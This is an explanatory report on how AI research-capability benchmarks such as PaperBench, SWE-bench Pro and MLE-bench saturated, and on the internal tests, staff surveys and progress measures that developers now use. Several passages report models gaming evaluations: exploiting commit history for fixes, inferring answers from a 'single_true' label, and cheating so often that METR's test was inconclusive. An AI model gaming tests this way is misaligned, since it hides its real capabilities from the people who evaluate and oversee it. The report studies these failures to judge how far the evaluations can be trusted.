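*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) changed the test further. It used only a small official subset of the Code-Dev papers and limited the standard agents to one hour, because they had improved little after the first hour in the original experiments. The time limit was a sensible way to save money with 2024's models, but it would hide the progress of a model that can make good use of a whole day.

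Qwen3.8-Max's first place also calls for caution, because PaperBench is the only one of the 12 coding tests in Qwen's comparison where it came first. On SWE-bench Pro, with faulty tasks corrected, it scored 67.7% and Fable 5 scored 80.0%. Qwen may have trained its model on similar tasks, or the model may have learned from the papers' original code, most of which has been online for years. Starace and colleagues had expected contamination to become a problem for later models. OpenAI keeps some additional papers private, which could help it check for contamination.

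The three best models are only 4.2 points apart, and the last 7 points could be mostly judge errors. Code-Dev is therefore saturated as a rule-out test.

OpenAI was still using PaperBench in its own safety testing at the end of 2025. It included PaperBench among four tests of AI self-improvement in its safety report on GPT-5.2, and used a ten-paper version for GPT-5.2-Codex. Halving the number of papers makes the test cheaper, but each paper is then worth 10 points, so one lucky or unlucky attempt can noticeably change the result.

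### What the code leaves untested

A high Code-Dev score shows that a model can read a difficult paper, work out what the experiments require and write code that another model grades as correct. That is a large part of a research engineer's job, and a model that can do it quickly could save a research team a lot of time.

But much can go wrong when the code runs. Training may become unstable, a dataset may be in the wrong format, or an experiment may finish normally but give the wrong answer because of a small bug. A researcher has to notice the problem, decide whether the code or the idea is at fault, and choose what to try next. Code-Dev tests almost none of this. The full test covers more of it, but the paper still supplies the question, the method and the expected answer. Testing whether agents can choose a question worth asking requires studies in which they do original research.

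*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a newer benchmark from UniPat AI, suggests that there is still a large gap between writing an experiment and getting valid results from it. It has 93 tasks from other fields, such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. Testers rerun each submission from scratch and give credit only for evidence that the rerun produces. The best of ten combinations of model and scaffold fully reproduced 13 tasks, meaning it scored above 90% on each. Seventy-one tasks were not fully reproduced by any combination. Average scores, which include partial credit, ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%. The agents often set up and ran the experiments well but failed to show that the results supported the paper's claim.

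The ten combinations included GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had scored around 90% on Code-Dev. Some of the difference in scores must come from the specialized scientific software, which is harder for a model to learn than ordinary machine-learning tools. A low score on PaperBenchX therefore cannot rule out dangerous AI R&D capability, since a model might be unable to simulate an antenna and still be very good at training language models.

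PaperBenchX includes a task only after an expert has completed it in the same environment that the agents will use, so each task has at least one known solution. This requirement would improve PaperBench, which has no such guarantee. Starace and colleagues did not expect even the original authors' code to get a perfect score, because it is often incomplete or has bugs.

Published results can also be hard to reproduce with the authors' code. *ReproBridge* (2026) examined 36 papers from the 2026 edition of the same machine-learning conference, all with official code, and checked 1,463 measurements from their main results tables. For 70.3% of the measurements, the reference results were numerically compatible with the paper. The rest failed because the numbers disagreed, the code did not run or the experiment needed too many resources.

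The effective ceiling of the full PaperBench is probably well below 100%. It is not necessarily 70%, because the papers are different, many of PaperBench's items concern code rather than results, and some results only have to show the right trend. The human score of 41.4% shows only that the ceiling is higher than 41.4% on three of the papers. A developer that ran the full test on a current model would learn more by comparing the model with skilled people given the same papers and the same number of hours than by measuring its distance from a perfect score.

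## Which test filled up fastest when all are measured alike?

SWE-bench Pro filled up fastest, with models closing about 74% of the gap between the initial best score and 100% within eight months of its launch. MLE-bench was the slowest of the four tests that allow this comparison, with about 53% of the gap closed in 16 months. PaperBench's Code-Dev version came closest to 100%. RE-Bench has no maximum score, so it needs a different measure.

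### The share of headroom closed

The tests started from different scores, so a rise in percentage points means different things on each. A test that starts at 43% can rise by 57 points at most, while one that starts at 17% can rise by 83. It is fairer to divide the rise by the room there was at the start:

share of headroom closed = (latest score − first score) / (100 − first score)

Deng and colleagues measured a best score of 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro at launch, and the best score has since risen to 80.3%. That is 57.0 of the 76.7 points it could have gained, or 74%. On MLE-bench, counting only leaderboard entries without declared leakage, the best score rose from 17.1% to 61.3%. That is 44.2 of a possible 82.9 points, or 53%.

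| Test | Launch | First best score | Later score | Months between | Headroom closed | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | 17.1% | 61.3% | 16 | 53% | Much of the rise came from better scaffolds |
| RE-Bench | November 2024 | No maximum | No maximum | – | – | Needs a comparison with people |
| SWE-Lancer | February 2025 | About 40% of the money | 81.4% of public coding jobs | 12 | About 69% | The two scores count different things |
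| PaperBench Code-Dev | April 2025 | 43.4% | 93.0% | 16 | 88% | Grades only the code, and the AI judge changed |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 | 74% | The first score was too low, and about 30% of tasks are broken |

Code-Dev lost more of its headroom than SWE-bench Pro but took twice as long. One way to allow for the difference in time is to compare how quickly the remaining headroom halved. SWE-bench Pro had about a quarter of its headroom left after eight months, so it halved about every four months. Code-Dev had about an eighth left after 16 months, so it halved about every five months. MLE-bench's headroom took about 15 months to halve once.

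A more recent score fits the same pace for SWE-bench Pro. Morph lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at 89.9%, a figure Anthropic reported itself. That score would mean models closed 87% of the headroom in 12 months, about as much as they closed on Code-Dev in 16 months.

SWE-bench Pro's lead over Code-Dev is less certain than these figures suggest, because trouble with its tools greatly lowered GPT-5's starting score of 23.3%. With a more generous set-up, GPT-5 scored 41.8%. Measured from that score, models closed 66% of the headroom in the first eight months. At that rate the headroom halved about every five months, much the same as on Code-Dev.

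SWE-Lancer has no two fully comparable scores. The closest are two OpenAI results, GPT-4.5's 37.3% from February 2025 and GPT-5.1 Codex's 66.3% from that November, a rise that closed 46% of the remaining gap to 100% in nine months. By this estimate, SWE-Lancer filled up more slowly than SWE-bench Pro and faster than MLE-bench. MLE-bench's figure would reach 71% with Pro² Agent's score of 76.0%, but that agent had twice the usual time for each competition.

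### What a lower ceiling does to the ranking

The formula assumes that a perfect solver would score 100%. If some tasks are impossible, the highest achievable score, or ceiling, should replace the 100, which raises the share of headroom closed. MLE-bench has seven competitions with crowded leaderboards or errors in their data and files. If nobody could win a medal in any of them, the ceiling would be 90.7% and models would have closed 60% of the headroom instead of 53%. On Code-Dev, a judge that wrongly failed 5% of correct items would lower the ceiling to 95% and raise the share closed from 88% to 96%.

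The same correction gives an impossible result for SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's audit implies a ceiling of about 75% to 77%, but the best score is higher than that, so models would have closed more than 100% of the headroom.

Opus 5.5's score, about 657 of the 731 tasks, makes the mismatch worse, because the model must have passed at least 175 of the 249 tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged broken. Scores on SWE-bench Verified have also exceeded their estimated ceiling of roughly 84%, and R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%.

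Fixes copied from the commit history may partly explain this. Morph describes a March 2026 report in which Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the history in 21 of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The model was using mini-swe-agent, the scaffold behind the top entries on Scale AI's leaderboard. The scaffold's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale hasn't said which version of the scaffold produced its scores.

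So the 74% accurately describes how fast published scores rose, but it is a poor estimate of how much room for genuine improvement remains. Scores on a cleaner set of tasks would help with that estimate. Morph says that Scale released such a set, a validated public split with 642 tasks, in September 2026.

### A different measure for RE-Bench

If RE-Bench's human reference score of 1 replaced the 100, shares would exceed 100% as soon as agents beat that score, and they would no longer measure how much room was left.

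A better measure is the working time at which human experts overtake agents. At launch this was between two and eight hours, probably close to eight, since the experts were only narrowly ahead at eight hours. It gets longer as agents improve. Researchers could update it by reusing the human results from 2024 and giving current agents the same two, eight and 32 hours.

Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro used only two-hour attempts, so it doesn't provide this figure, and RE-Bench is left out of the ranking.

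### Three dates that people confuse

"Filled up" can mean that scores on a test have begun to climb steeply, that the test no longer separates the leading models, or that it can no longer support a rule-out. These can happen months apart, and the rule-out can fail first.

If a developer had used SWE-bench Pro with an indicative threshold of 50%, the rule-out would have ended on November 24, 2025, with the Claude Opus 4.5 score that began the steep climb. More than six months later, in June 2026, the test was still useful for ranking leading models. R&D World's table had Mythos 5 at 80.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%.

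If every model scores about 5%, a test can't rank them, but it may still be excellent for ruling out an ability. A rule-out depends on how far the best score is below the threshold, not on how far apart the scores are.

It can be hard to tell when a test stops separating models, because the answer may differ between leaderboards. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, the top two models score 61.5% and 59.1%, each with a margin of error of more than 3 points, so they share first place. But in developers' self-reported scores, Opus 5.5 leads the next model by more than 8 points.

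A failed rule-out also doesn't mean a model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", despite its score of 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied when tests stop separating leading models. They reviewed 61 reports by major AI developers and the most cited benchmark papers, then added benchmarks to fill gaps. The final sample had 60 text-based benchmarks, between one and 114 months old. It included the original SWE-bench but none of the five tests compared here.

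Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance alone might produce:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

If the five scores are almost identical, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. If the gap equals one standard error, the index is 0.37. The researchers call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or above, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more.

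The number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the researchers estimated chance variation. Because benchmarks differ enormously in size, they used the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself. A test with 731 tasks is treated as if it had 27, which makes the estimated chance variation much larger. When the researchers used the full number of tasks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, which range from very low to very high saturation. The ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.92, so the study is more reliable about which tests are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

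A high index can also be temporary. In early April 2026, at least five models had reported scores between 54.2% and 57.7% on SWE-bench Pro. The formula gives an index of about 0.93 for those scores, in the study's highest category. By June, the five best scores ranged from 64.3% to 80.3%, and the index had fallen to about 0.17. Akhtar and colleagues call a plateau stagnation, rather than saturation, when scores are not yet near the test's ceiling, but they admit that the two are hard to tell apart. Their index can't distinguish them by itself because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

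### Which designs lasted longer

Hidden test sets did not slow saturation. The study's eight private benchmarks were about as saturated as its 52 public ones. With so few private benchmarks, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but on SWE-bench Pro, too, scores on the private commercial tasks rose almost as much as those on the public ones. Models can still get better at the tasks when a test is private, and that improvement is enough to make the test useless for ruling out a capability.

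Akhtar and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice, or from varying the wording of questions. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more durable mostly because they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of similar age, though the researchers could not fully separate this from the effect of age.

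Age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age had a modest effect, with 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past 24 months saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own. The number of tasks matters partly because of how the index is calculated. More tasks mean a smaller standard error, so the same gap between two models gives a lower index on a larger test.

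A larger test is still better for ranking, because it can detect smaller differences, but it helps less with a rule-out. Doubling the number of SWE-bench Pro tasks would have narrowed the margin of error around Opus 4.5's 52%, but wouldn't have brought the score back well below 50%.

### Are useful lives getting shorter?

MLE-bench and SWE-bench Pro passed 50% within weeks of each other in late 2025. In the comparison table, MLE-bench took nearly 14 months to reach that score and SWE-bench Pro took 66 days, but most of that difference is because SWE-bench Pro launched 11 months later. Claude Opus 4.5, which took SWE-bench Pro past 50%, also scored 72.9% on PaperBench Code-Dev.

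If one generation of models gets past several tests at about the same time, the newest test will have lasted the shortest time, even if models were improving at a constant rate. The tests also cover different kinds of work, and models had more generous scaffolds on some than on others. Four measurable cases are too few to separate these effects from a real trend.

The larger study can't answer the question either. Akhtar and colleagues looked at each benchmark once, so they know how saturated it was at a certain age but not when it became saturated. They found that 42.9% of the youngest group were already saturated, but nobody knows what share of the older benchmarks were saturated at that age.

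The five cases show that a low first score doesn't guarantee that a test will stay useful for long. First scores on MLE-bench and SWE-bench Pro were only about 6 points apart, but scores on one stayed below 50% for roughly six times as long as on the other. To find out whether newer tests fill up faster, researchers would need to compare how long scores took to pass the same threshold on many tests of the same kind of work, launched in different years with similar first scores.

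## What have developers used since these tests filled up?

OpenAI now relies mainly on tests drawn from its own research, while Anthropic relies on its staff's judgment and on estimates of how fast its research is advancing. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench for Gemini 3 Pro. The new evidence is closer to real AI research than most of the old benchmarks, but outsiders can check less of it. OpenAI's new tests did not support a rule-out for long. The company determined in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had not reached High AI self-improvement capability, and in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had.

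### Why OpenAI replaced its own tests

OpenAI introduced its current suite with GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. It said it had dropped Monorepo-Bench, which used changes that programmers had made to OpenAI's own code, because models were saturating it. It also dropped OPQA, a set of problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects, after finding that some were impossible to solve under test conditions.

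Both tests were private, but they had the same faults as the public SWE-bench Verified. The impossible problems are the more serious fault for safety because they make a model look less capable than it is.

The new suite has five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | Fix bugs in past OpenAI experiments | Share of bugs solved |
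| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness and speed |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | Reduction in training time |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an unfinished language model | Progress toward the finished version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve Kaggle-style competitions | Rank among strong reference solutions |

OpenAI also combines results from such tasks into a single index. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. An index is convenient for tracking progress but can mislead in a rule-out. Suppose automated research needs all five skills. A model that scores 90% on four tests and zero on the fifth averages 72%, higher than a model that scores 60% on all five, even though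 the first model completely lacks a necessary skill.

### Bugs that took researchers hours or days

The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI chose debugging because an unnoticed bug wastes computing power and delays research. Finding a bug often requires searching through a lot of information but rarely requires building anything new, so the company expects models to improve at debugging before other research skills.

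The evaluation also has six auditing tasks. In these, the model has to rediscover a problem that OpenAI found in a real experiment, either misbehavior by an AI system or a faulty training environment. Nobody tells the model what to look for.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 bugs out of 41. OpenAI described this as a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but still below its indicative threshold for High, which the text of the safety report doesn't give. OpenAI is more open about biology in the same report. For one test on fixing laboratory errors, it gives a threshold of 36.4% and explains that an expert at the 80th percentile got this score.

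The missing threshold matters because a test of 41 bugs is small. If they are a fair sample of the bugs researchers meet, Astra's 32 successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 63% to 88%. If the threshold were 85%, Astra would have crossed it by fixing just three more bugs. The result would be much more reassuring with a threshold of 95%.

An advantage of using solved bugs is that the highest achievable score should be close to 100%, since somebody fixed every one of them. But OPQA also came from real work, and some of its problems were still impossible in the test. A researcher can ask the colleague who wrote the code or look at an old experiment on another machine, but a model in a closed test environment may be able to do neither. The test also leaves out any bugs that OpenAI's researchers never found, which may be the hardest.

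OpenAI later added an appendix with results for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both scored slightly lower than the GPT-5.6 models of the same names, and OpenAI determined that neither reached High. The appendix also says that Astra's debugging score was below the *Critical* threshold, while the main text compares it with High. These statements are compatible, since a score below High should also be below Critical, but they leave some doubt about which threshold OpenAI was using.

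### Faster chips and faster training

KernelGen 1P tests a model's ability to write fast kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on an AI chip, such as multiplying large grids of numbers. The model gets reference materials, a place to develop its code, and tests of correctness and speed. It must work out how unfamiliar hardware behaves and then make its kernel faster than a baseline. It may not move the calculation to an ordinary processor or manipulate the timer.

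OpenAI reported that Astra performed strongly. Faster kernels let a company run more experiments on the same chips, so a model that writes them could speed up research even without contributing new ideas. But writing a fast kernel is a well-defined problem with a quick, exact measure of success, like most of the tasks on which models have improved fastest.

NanoGPT has the same advantage. The model gets one H100, a powerful AI chip, and a script that trains a small language model. It has to reach the same quality of language model in less time. OpenAI calculates the score as

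score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If the original script took 40 minutes, cutting it to 20 would score 50%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which on that example would mean about 11 minutes, or 3.6 times as fast as the original.

The formula makes later progress look small. A model that trained twice as fast as the best human solution would score about 86%, only 14 points above that solution. RE-Bench's logarithmic scale avoids this. NanoGPT's highest achievable score is also unknown, because 100% would require training a language model in zero time.

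Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautioned that a small training script can't show whether a model could design and run the training of a leading AI system. A large run is difficult partly because developers must decide which untested changes are safe to include, and a mistake may not appear until the company has spent a lot of money.

### Training another model

PostTrainBench is a public test of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. An AI agent gets a base model and a target benchmark, and has to raise the model's score within a time limit, which is 10 hours per attempt in the full test. The agent chooses the training data and method, then uses its intermediate results to decide what to try next.

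OpenAI's Lite version gives the agent five hours on one H100. It pairs each of three base models (two sizes of Qwen3, and SmolLM3) with each of four benchmarks, making 12 tasks. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, short Python programs and the use of software functions. The agent has internet access and a collection of ready-made datasets.

For each task, OpenAI compares the agent's result with the instruction-tuned version of the same model, meaning a version that has already been through post-training:

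score = (agent's model − base model) / (instruction-tuned model − base model)

If the base model gets 20% on the target benchmark and the instruction-tuned version gets 70%, an agent whose version gets 45% has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. An agent scores 1 if its version matches or beats the instruction-tuned one, and 0 if its version is worse than the base model.

The upper limit is the instruction-tuned model's score, but matching that score is a smaller achievement than making a model as generally useful. The agent can concentrate on one benchmark and neglect everything else, whereas an instruction-tuned model has to do many things well. Once agents match its score on all 12 tasks, the test will show no further progress. OpenAI could remove the limit and let scores rise above 1, but it would then need another standard for interpreting the higher scores.

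A small gap between the base and instruction-tuned models can also make the results erratic. The competition mathematics benchmark, AIME 2025, has 30 problems. If the instruction-tuned model solves three more than the base model, one lucky answer is worth a third of the whole score.

GPT-5.6 Sol and the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra did better than GPT-5.5 at choosing data and running experiments in the time available. But they often tried the same few strategies, and could not reliably design a complete training recipe for different models and goals. At higher reasoning efforts, models sometimes focused so narrowly on the evaluation that their results got worse. This complicates elicitation, because developers can't assume that the highest setting gives the best performance.

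OpenAI uses another AI model to look for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a score of zero to any attempt it flags. All four benchmarks are public and the agent can go online, so the reliability of the scores depends heavily on how well this model detects cheating.

GPT-5.6 Sol has also done some post-training for OpenAI. A researcher gave it short instructions to find suitable settings, choose the chips, start training the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and check that everything was running. OpenAI employee Jason Liu later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had to adapt them to Luna and run the job, according to an update from The Decoder. Liu estimated that this would have taken two staff researchers about two extra weeks.

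The Luna job was larger and more consequential than anything in PostTrainBench Lite, but it involved less design. This suggests that a model can save researchers weeks of work before it can reliably invent a training recipe, so a rule-out based only on PostTrainBench could miss this kind of speedup.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI changed its determination about the High threshold for AI self-improvement on November 17, 2026, 75 days after it released GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion, from the safety report published that day, that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold but GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra "the first model we are deploying externally" at that level, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier.

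High means that a model can serve as a very good engineering assistant for every researcher, not that it can automate research. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these reports in detail, praised the company for admitting that the model had reached High but doubted that the precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

OpenAI next needs a way to rule out Critical capability in self-improvement, which it equates with fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities. For self-improvement, it has a section on evaluations for High and another on "additional informational assessments", but none specifically on Critical.

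A test for Critical would have to be much harder than fixing known bugs or speeding up a small training script, because a model could do both extremely well and still depend on people to decide what to study. OpenAI could also look for the lasting fivefold acceleration in progress that its definition includes, but it would then have to measure the pace of its research as well as its models' abilities.

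### Anthropic's change from tests to surveys

Anthropic ran out of useful automated tests earlier. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tasks that they could no longer help rule out that ability.

In one of these tasks, for example, the model has to speed up code that trains a small language model, much as in OpenAI's NanoGPT test. Claude models' speed-up grew from about threefold to about 52-fold in about a year. On OpenAI's scale, those results would be 67% and 98%, but the two companies' tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

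The score on Anthropic's task has no fixed maximum, but the task no longer works as a rule-out test because a 52-fold speed-up is far too large to suggest that the model lacks the skill. The result also doesn't mean that Claude makes research 52 times as fast, because a small script can contain a lot of obvious waste and most research involves much more than making one program run faster.

Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 staff members about Opus 4.6. None thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolds and tools. The question matched the threshold more closely than any coding score had. The staff had also seen the model do real work, where it might misunderstand a goal or fail to notice that a result made no sense.

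But 16 people are a small sample. Even if 17% of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could be made into a replacement, a random group of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. The answers also depend on what each person counted as an entry-level researcher and how much they thought tools could improve in three months.

People can be wrong about their own productivity too. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about whether today's tools save time, but it shows that sincere and skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up.

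### Has AI doubled the speed of research?

A doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it, also meets Anthropic's current threshold.

Looking at the company's overall rate of progress avoids having to find tasks that represent research. Poor judgment should limit that rate even if the model writes excellent code, and a useful ability that no benchmark covers should raise it.

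The difficulty is to measure the rate and find the cause of any change. With the ninefold gain that Anthropic's example assumes for a normal year, the calculation is

speed-up = log(total gain) / log(9)

A 27-fold gain in one year would be 1.5 times the normal rate. But suppose computing power grew sixfold because Anthropic bought more chips, while algorithms improved threefold as usual. The total gain would be 18-fold, or 1.3 times the normal rate, even if automated research contributed nothing. Anthropic would have to separate the effect of buying chips from the effect of its models' work.

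A company would also need to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, which gets harder as fewer researchers work without it. The company could compare similar projects with and without AI help, but it would have to forgo that help on some of them.

The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so it can give some warning before the acceleration happens. But that expectation is another judgment that people outside the company can't easily test.

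### Counting the work that models do

Both companies have begun publishing records of how much research work their models do. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its contribution could affect the result.

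The index does not measure research speed. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work. The real effect could be greater, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude and correcting its work.

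OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents did better on these in October than on the shorter tasks in March.

The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. A model can therefore take over much of one part of a researcher's job while remaining unreliable at another.

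These rates are also lower than one might expect from METR's tests, which fits Naam's calculations from companies' own data. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, but agents at OpenAI failed more than half of the real tasks lasting two to four hours. The comparison is rough because the methods differ.

The trend will understate the models' improvement if researchers give agents harder jobs over time, and overstate it if they learn which jobs agents do well and give them more of those. Grouping jobs by length doesn't remove the problem, because two three-hour jobs can be very different.

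OpenAI researchers' use of agents is easier to measure but harder to interpret. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, it would have cost $23,000, up 105%. Heavy use shows that researchers find the agents worth running, but an agent that fails repeatedly can use more computing power than one that succeeds on the first try.

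OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers think the agents matter a great deal. This is relevant to High even if the agents are nowhere near replacing the researchers.

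### Closer to real research

The debugging evaluation and the records of agents' work are closer to AI research than SWE-bench Pro is, because they come from the kind of organization whose research the capability thresholds describe. A bug that wasted days of an OpenAI researcher's time is more relevant to whether a model could speed up OpenAI's research than a missing feature in a library catalog is.

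The rest of OpenAI's suite is a smaller change. Kernels, training scripts and Kaggle competitions give the model a clear goal and a number to improve. RE-Bench already tested this kind of work in 2024, and PaperBench's full test included more of the work of running experiments and checking findings. None of the five new tests requires the model to choose a research question, persuade colleagues that it matters and abandon it if the evidence is poor.

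Surveys and records of work can include these activities, so they cover a broader question than a test does, but the answer is less certain. A developer can count exactly how many of 41 bugs a model fixed, but can't measure as precisely how much the model contributed to a successful research project.

### Private tests and contamination

Developers have a good reason to keep some tests private, because a model can recall public material from its training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity test that uses known weaknesses in a web browser's code. OpenAI found that on one task, Astra failed to exploit the weakness it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI built another version of the test from weaknesses that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra's success rate on it was 31.5%. The newer weaknesses may have been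 harder, but the drop shows that a perfect score on old public material can prove little.

OpenAI's research bugs should have similar protection because the code and fixes are not on the internet. KernelGen 1P uses OpenAI's own hardware, for which there is probably little public code to copy. But a company that trains models on its internal code could accidentally expose them to the answers, and it has to check for this itself.

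NanoGPT is less protected against memorization. OpenAI's description links to a November 2024 record in the public NanoGPT contest, which is apparently the script that models start from. If so, a model may have memorized some of the improvements that contestants have published since then. PostTrainBench uses well-known public benchmarks, but its agent has to train a model that performs well on them, which takes more than memorizing a few answers.

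Surveys and measures of research speed have no answer key that a model could memorize, but people can influence the results. Staff who know the threshold may also know how a high answer would hurt the company, and people who classify tasks can change the result even if the work stays the same.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone could download the public part of SWE-bench Pro, inspect a suspicious task and run a model on it. This allowed CAIS and Artificial Analysis to discover that models were copying answers, and it allowed OpenAI to audit the test even though another company had made it. People outside OpenAI can't check its 41 research bugs in this way.

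Outsiders can't check a private test for faults, which is a stronger objection than a general complaint about secrecy. OPQA contained impossible problems that only OpenAI was in a position to discover. OpenAI had a similar problem with a private biology test on protein binding. Some models under development guessed how many of the answers were correct from a label in the test environment that included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading records of the models' attempts, and retired the test. It deserves credit for finding the fault, but outsiders had no chance to find it sooner.

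Mowshowitz had already complained that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 left out much that Anthropic normally includes. Without the threshold, the tasks or the records of failed attempts, readers can't tell much from a test score about whether the developer judged the model correctly. Staff surveys have the same weakness, because outsiders can read the totals but can't ask the respondents what they meant.

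Both companies could publish the thresholds, the number of attempts and the margins of error without spoiling the tasks or revealing confidential research, even if publishing the tasks themselves would do both. OpenAI itself argues that AI companies should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

Outside experts can also examine private evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a version without the usual refusals, access to the model's private reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

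METR's test was inconclusive because Sol cheated so often. When METR excluded the runs in which Sol cheated, it estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below Critical, based partly on other test results and incident reports that OpenAI had shared. This was an outside check, but it depended on information from OpenAI and addressed the Critical threshold rather than the lower High threshold.

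OpenAI's safety reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra include outside evaluations for biology and cybersecurity but none in their sections on self-improvement.

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on access to employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors' stated purpose is to examine the models' alignment and OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. It does not include measuring how much the models speed up research, although access to employees and internal systems is what an outside group would need to do that.

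## How much does a low score on a harder test establish?

On its own, a low score on a hard test establishes that one model, with one scaffold and one budget, failed most of one set of tasks. To conclude that the model can't automate AI research, a developer must also show that extra effort doesn't raise the score much, that the test has enough tasks to rule out luck, and that a model that could do the research would be very likely to pass them. Even then, the conclusion covers the model only as it was when the developer tested it. Broken tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro weaken the evidence further, but these conditions would apply even to a test with no faults.

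### More effort, higher scores

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much scores depend on the amount of work a model can do on each task. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much higher limits than usual, allowing between 5 and 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and up to 999 submitted answers per task. The table shows the average gains on four of the benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, FrontierMath of advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert questions from many fields.

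| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from more tokens | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |

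The two gains overlap, so adding them would count some successes twice.

Models gained 14.4 points on SWE-bench Pro when they could submit more than once, but a developer that varied only the token limit would conclude that they could score almost no higher. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was right, which is feedback a user may not have. Without that feedback, the gain was still 12.7 points, and models that found a correct answer tended to keep it. Three or four submissions were enough for about 90% of the gain.

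A small budget may hide more of a newer model's ability than an older one's, and the newest models are the ones a developer most needs to test properly. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally continued to improve as the budget grew. This evidence is thin because it comes from only 12 problems. Newer models also gained less than older ones from splitting a budget among ten separate attempts.

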